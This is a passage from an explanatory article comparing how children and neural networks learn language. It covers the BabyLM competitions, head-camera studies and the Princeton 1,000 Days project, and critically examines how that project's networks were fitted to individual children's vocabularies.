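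Another possibility is that children are born expecting certain kinds of structure. Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths showed in 2025 how to give a network such a bias. They first trained it on many small artificial languages that all favoured the same kinds of pattern, then used the resulting parameters as its starting point. The network could then learn a new artificial pattern from very few examples. But when they trained it on real speech to children, it predicted the speech only slightly better than a network that started from random values. The work shows that the right starting point can reduce the amount of data a network needs, but leaves open what children are born expecting.

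Finally, children hear speech that differs from the text of web pages, and they may replay the same experience many times in memory. Both are fairly easy to imitate in a network, and researchers have done so repeatedly.

### The BabyLM competitions

Alex Warstadt and other researchers launched the BabyLM competition in 2023. Entrants could train a model on at most 10 million words or on at most 100 million, which is roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12. The organisers supplied a mixture of speech to children, other conversations, subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. One of their main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The kettles on the stove are hot" and "The kettles on the stove is hot". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

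Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won both of these tracks in 2023. Their model was trained to fill in missing words, as BERT is, and each layer could use the output of every earlier layer, not only the one just before it. On the organisers' tests, models based on this design outperformed some trained on trillions of words.

Many other entrants tried ordering the text from simple to complex, as Elman had done 30 years earlier. The organisers found that these curricula mostly failed, with modest gains at best. One likely reason is that gradient descent leads a network to learn simple word statistics before longer patterns even when the text is shuffled, so arranging the text in advance may add little. Rubruck and colleagues found that an ordered course helped most when people had a simple habit to unlearn, and ordinary text may rarely create that situation.

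In 2024 Charpentier and Samuel won again with GPT-BERT, which combines the GPT and BERT objectives. It chose the right sentence in about 86 per cent of the BLiMP pairs when trained on 100 million words, and in about 81 per cent when trained on 10 million. It did much worse on EWoK, which tests whether a model can tell a plausible situation from an implausible one. Its scores were about 58 and 55 per cent respectively, where guessing would give 50.

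A new track that year let entrants train models on images as well as text, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. The organisers found that entries that used more computing tended to score higher. Some of the most successful models had gone through the same text hundreds of times, which made the limit of 100 million words less restrictive than it looked. The organisers therefore allowed no more than ten passes through the text for 2025.

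They also added an interaction track, in which a small model could learn from the responses of a larger one. For example, Jonas Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write stories and rewarded it according to a larger model's ratings of their readability, coherence and creativity. They reported that 1 million words of this training improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of next-word prediction.

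That is a striking reduction, but the teacher had learned from an enormous amount of text. Its ratings passed on some of what it had learned, so the student's word count doesn't include all the language behind its training. Parents also pass on what they know, but they learned it from a human amount of language. The track shows that feedback can be very efficient when a good teacher is available. It provides less evidence about whether the whole process, teacher included, could work without trillions of words.

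The 2026 competition added a multilingual track. This matters for comparisons with children because nearly all the evidence so far comes from English, where word order conveys much of the grammar and word endings change relatively little.

### Grammar first, and knowledge much later

The BabyLM text contains about as much language as a child hears, but no child has heard that particular mixture. Feng and colleagues instead used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by children between 6 and 36 months old. They trained models on the speech recorded in each of 20 English-speaking families, and on combinations of families. The table shows the results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, averaged over five runs for each set of text.

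| Training text | Grammar | Word similarity | Properties of categories | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average family (142,000 tokens) | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest family (726,000 tokens) | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The word similarity score is a correlation with people's judgements of which words are alike, so zero means no agreement. The other tests offer two choices, so chance is 50 per cent. The model's grammar improved clearly with more training text. Its knowledge of which words are similar improved a little, and it learned almost nothing about what follows from belonging to a category or about how the world works.

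2.8 million tokens is still much less than a child hears, so Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4. All four scores rose with the logarithm of the amount of text. But these conversations were probably richer in facts than real talk at home, so the results can't show how much a model would learn about the world from 200 million words of ordinary family conversation.

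Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home is too limited for learning about the wider world, and that books and outings may fill the gap. Another, simpler problem is probably that text-only models miss knowledge that speakers take for granted. People seldom tell a toddler that a dropped cup will fall, for example, because the toddler can see it happen.

Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families sometimes differed by several points, so the amount of speech was not the only thing that mattered. Feng and colleagues examined 175 features of the transcripts for an explanation and found several associated with better results, including how much the children said and how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other word classes were. With only 25 sets of text to compare, some of these associations could be due to chance. The researchers also found no consistent benefit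 from mixing speech from several families when the total amount stayed the same.

### One child's view

A model that can see might learn some of what people leave unsaid. Vong, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), using recordings from a camera that an Australian boy called Sam wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of his waking hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids* (2024). The recordings contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances from the people around him.

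The network learned to give a frame and an utterance a high similarity if they had occurred together and a low one if they hadn't, rather than to predict the next word. Suppose it gives a frame a similarity of 2 to the utterance that went with it, and 1 and 0 to two others. Turning these scores into probabilities, as in the kettle example, gives the right utterance a probability of 0.665, for a loss of 0.41. Gradient descent then raises the first similarity and lowers the others. This works only if enough of the utterances are about what the child is looking at, and many weren't. In one frame, for example, an adult said "You want the blocks too" while a hand covered the blocks.

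Vong and colleagues gave the trained network a word and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. With plain pictures of objects from outside the recordings, it was right about 35 per cent of the time. According to an article reposted by Portside, it did better with objects that appeared often and always looked much the same, and "toy" was harder to learn because it can refer to almost anything.

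So a general learning method can connect some nouns with objects using a very small part of one child's experience. This is good evidence against the idea that such learning needs special inborn knowledge about words. Brenden Lake, who took part in the research, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get. This experiment seems too narrow to support that conclusion. The network received written transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound, and it didn't learn to speak or understand sentences.

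Results on harder tests have been less encouraging. In 2026 researchers from Meta, Stanford and other institutions introduced EgoBabyVLM, a challenge based on about 1,000 hours of video from children's head cameras. According to *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a report by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, models that handle tidy collections of images well did much worse with these recordings. Adding video therefore does not by itself close the data gap. A network trained on video cannot choose where to look, pick things up or ask about them, as a child can.

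### Which words come first

A model could learn as many words as a child from the same amount of language, but in a different order. Researchers usually measure the order in children with a checklist called the CDI, on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children know it.

In 2022 Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen traced when several language models learned over 600 words from the checklist. How common a word was affected the models' learning far more than it affects children's. Children tend to learn words for concrete things early, even when these are fairly rare, but the models showed no similar tendency. Like children, the models learned words more slowly if those words tended to appear in long sentences.

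Predictability may explain part of the order in which children learn words. In 2023, Eva Portelance and colleagues calculated the average surprisal of words in speech to children in five languages. Children learned verbs, adjectives and grammatical words earlier when those words were easier to predict from context, even after the researchers allowed for how common and concrete the words were. The same was not true of nouns, which make up much of a toddler's early vocabulary.

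Feng and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis with their child-scale models. None of the models' loss values predicted children's age of acquisition better than word frequency did. Their abstract emphasises that loss and age of acquisition were correlated, but that is little reason to prefer the models if counting words predicts age of acquisition just as well.

The blind children in Campbell's study had vocabularies as concrete as those of sighted children, so sight alone can't explain why children, unlike models, learn words like "cow" and "egg" early. Blind children can still touch an egg, ask for one and notice that other people care about it. A child also has more use for "egg" than for "the", whereas training a model to reduce prediction loss favours learning "the" first.

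### A thousand days of speech

The recordings in these studies cover only a small part of each child's life, but Uri Hasson and his colleagues at Princeton set out to record nearly all of what infants heard at home. They put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes and recorded 17 infants for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. They collected about 1.18 million hours of material (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*). Families could have recordings deleted, and the children will be able to delete their own when they turn 18.

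Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained eight separate networks of the same design on the recordings of eight of these children. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* published it that November, as Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* for the Russian science site N+1.

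Each network started with random parameters and received sound, not text. Its first part, the encoder, assigned every 20 milliseconds of speech to one of 512 categories. It developed these categories itself by learning to fill in hidden stretches of speech. The second part, the decoder, learned to predict the next category, much as a language model predicts the next token. A word such as "kettle" is a long series of these categories. If the network is familiar with the word, it should be able to predict most of the series with confidence.

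The researchers fed each network its child's speech one day at a time, in the original order. Training began at a simulated age of two months with two hours of speech a day, increasing to eight hours by 14 months. At the end of each day, they trained the network again on speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be chosen. They intended this as a rough equivalent of replay during sleep.

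For the child called Coral, the network's units distinguished 38 of the 39 English phonemes by about 15 months. Phonemes are the basic sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as "p" and "b". The missing one was the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in the recordings. On average, the eight networks learned 37.5 phonemes, mostly between 12 and 15 months. The test was fairly lenient, since a phoneme counted as learned if units specific to it covered at least 30 per cent of its occurrences. Still, the networks learned without being given a list of English phonemes or any indication that phonemes exist.

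To count the words each network had learned, Raviv and colleagues tested it every week on the following week's speech. A word counted as learned once the network had confidently predicted at least 90 per cent of its duration on 15 occasions. They compared the results with monthly reports from parents on 649 words. At 12 months, Coral understood 97 of them. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each child's progress and another to the network's, then compared the ages at which the two reached 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of the list. The average difference was 22 days, ranging from 15 to 56 days across the children.

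### What the network needed

Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, but her network learned very little from a single pass and still did poorly after five. It needed about 25 to 30 passes, and more than that brought little benefit.

Replay on this scale would be difficult for a brain. With eight hours of speech a day and 25 exposures, the network had to process another 192 hours after each day ended. An infant who slept for 12 hours would have to replay speech at 16 times its original speed throughout. Recordings from rats show that the hippocampus can replay experiences several times faster than they happened, but in short bursts. The number of exposures is probably better evidence of how slowly gradient descent learns than of what happens in an infant's sleep.

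It also helps to explain the data gap. A large language model can learn from a single pass because the same patterns repeat in different sentences across trillions of words. A network with 10 million words a year has to get that repetition from repeated exposure to the same sentences. Even with 25 exposures to each sentence, it processed only 250 million words a year, thousands of times fewer than a large model processes. But it learned only sounds and the forms of words, while a large model learns much more.

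Coral's network also learned fewer words when it was trained on less speech. With 10 per cent of each day's speech, a little under an hour, it learned none of the 649 words by 24 months. With 30 per cent it learned 80, and with 70 per cent it learned about nine tenths as many as with the full recordings. Raviv and colleagues conclude that researchers need very dense recordings to model how a child learns, which seems right for a network of this kind.

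The network may have failed partly because it had too little training, since a tenth of the speech also meant a tenth of the updates if the other settings stayed the same. Its failure therefore doesn't show that a child who heard an hour of speech a day would learn no words. Some children do learn to talk with little speech addressed to them. In 2017 Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated that adults among the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, spoke to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. These children overhear other conversations, and the Princeton recordings also included speech that wasn't meant for the child, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they are a reason to be careful about assuming that a child needs as much speech as the network did.

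### How much of the match was built in

The recordings from the children's homes contained too much noise and echo to use directly, so the researchers had one program transcribe the speech and another read the transcripts aloud. The second program used eight female voices for each home, one of them modelled on the child's mother. This removed the noise, the overlapping voices and the natural variation in pronunciation that the children heard. The network started with no knowledge of English, but its input had been interpreted and cleaned up by programs that had already learned English from large amounts of speech.

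The experiment therefore leaves out one of the hardest parts of an infant's task. Raviv and colleagues acknowledge this and reserved the first two simulated months for a future version that can separate speech from other sounds. Their result also contrasts with Kuhl's. The network learned phonemes from sound alone, so clean speech, at least, must contain the information needed to learn them. In Kuhl's study, infants who heard only recordings of Mandarin didn't use that information.

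The word "learned" also meant different things for the network and the child. A parent marks "ball" on the checklist if they believe the child understands it, whereas the network only had to predict how "ball" sounds in context. The network had no way to connect a word with anything outside speech, so it could predict a word's sounds without understanding it, like someone who knows a foreign song by heart. It could be a reasonable model of how infants become familiar with the sounds of words, which is an important step. But its vocabulary count measures a different ability from the child's, so the agreement between the two is hard to interpret.

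The rule of 15 correct predictions also meant that common words were bound to come first. If a family used a word once a week, the network could not get credit for it in less than 15 weeks, however well it predicted the word. The rule alone could produce some of the strong agreement that Raviv and colleagues report in the order in which nouns were learned. The checklist has weaknesses too. It records each word as known or unknown, although Frank and colleagues found that word recognition improves gradually. One parent reported that a child called Beryl understood more than 150 words at eight months, which the researchers considered exceptionally high.

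The greatest difficulty is with the timing. Raviv and colleagues adjusted three settings for each child using that child's own vocabulary record:

| Setting | How they chose it |
|---|---|
| Number of exposures | Whichever of 25, 30, 35 or 40 made the network's progress best match the child's |
| Number of updates per hour of speech | So that the network had made about 100,000 updates, enough for the encoder to settle, by the age when the child understood 50 words |
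| When the decoder starts learning quickly | The age when the child understood about half the words on the list |

The last setting matters most. The decoder's learning rate follows an S-shaped curve. With the researchers' settings, it climbs from 10 to 90 per cent of its full value in about 14,600 updates, or only a few weeks of simulated time. They placed the middle of this climb at the age when the child had reached half of the list, so the network's vocabulary would very likely start growing quickly at about the same age.

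The children reached half of the list at ages from about 12 to 22 months, and the networks reproduced this range well. The estimated amount of speech in the children's homes varied much less, from 2,670 to 3,806 words an hour, and every network had the same schedule of waking hours. Most of the difference in the networks' timing must therefore have come from the fitted settings. Raviv and colleagues say these settings represent differences between the learners themselves. This is possible, but the study has no independent measure of such differences.

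Some of the comparison also relied on estimates. Parents' reports of which words their children understood ended at 16 months, so the researchers extended the children's curves from there. Coral's 632 words at 24 months is one of these estimates. The researchers also extended the curves of three of the eight networks, because there was too little usable speech from those homes.

The 22 days therefore reflect how closely the networks could be fitted to the children more than how well they predicted them. The agreement was weaker where the settings didn't force a match. The networks tended to start learning words a little later than the children and then learn them faster, as an abrupt rise in the learning rate might produce. The schedule also matters for Frank's finding that vocabulary growth accelerates in children but not in small language models. Growth accelerated in the Princeton networks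 partly because the researchers had built a kind of maturation into the training program, so their results can't show that it would accelerate under ordinary gradient descent alone.

A better test would be to choose the settings from a child's first few months of data and use them to predict the rest. Researchers could also give all eight networks the same settings. If the networks still learned at different speeds, and the faster networks corresponded to the children who learned faster, the difference would have to come from the speech in each home.
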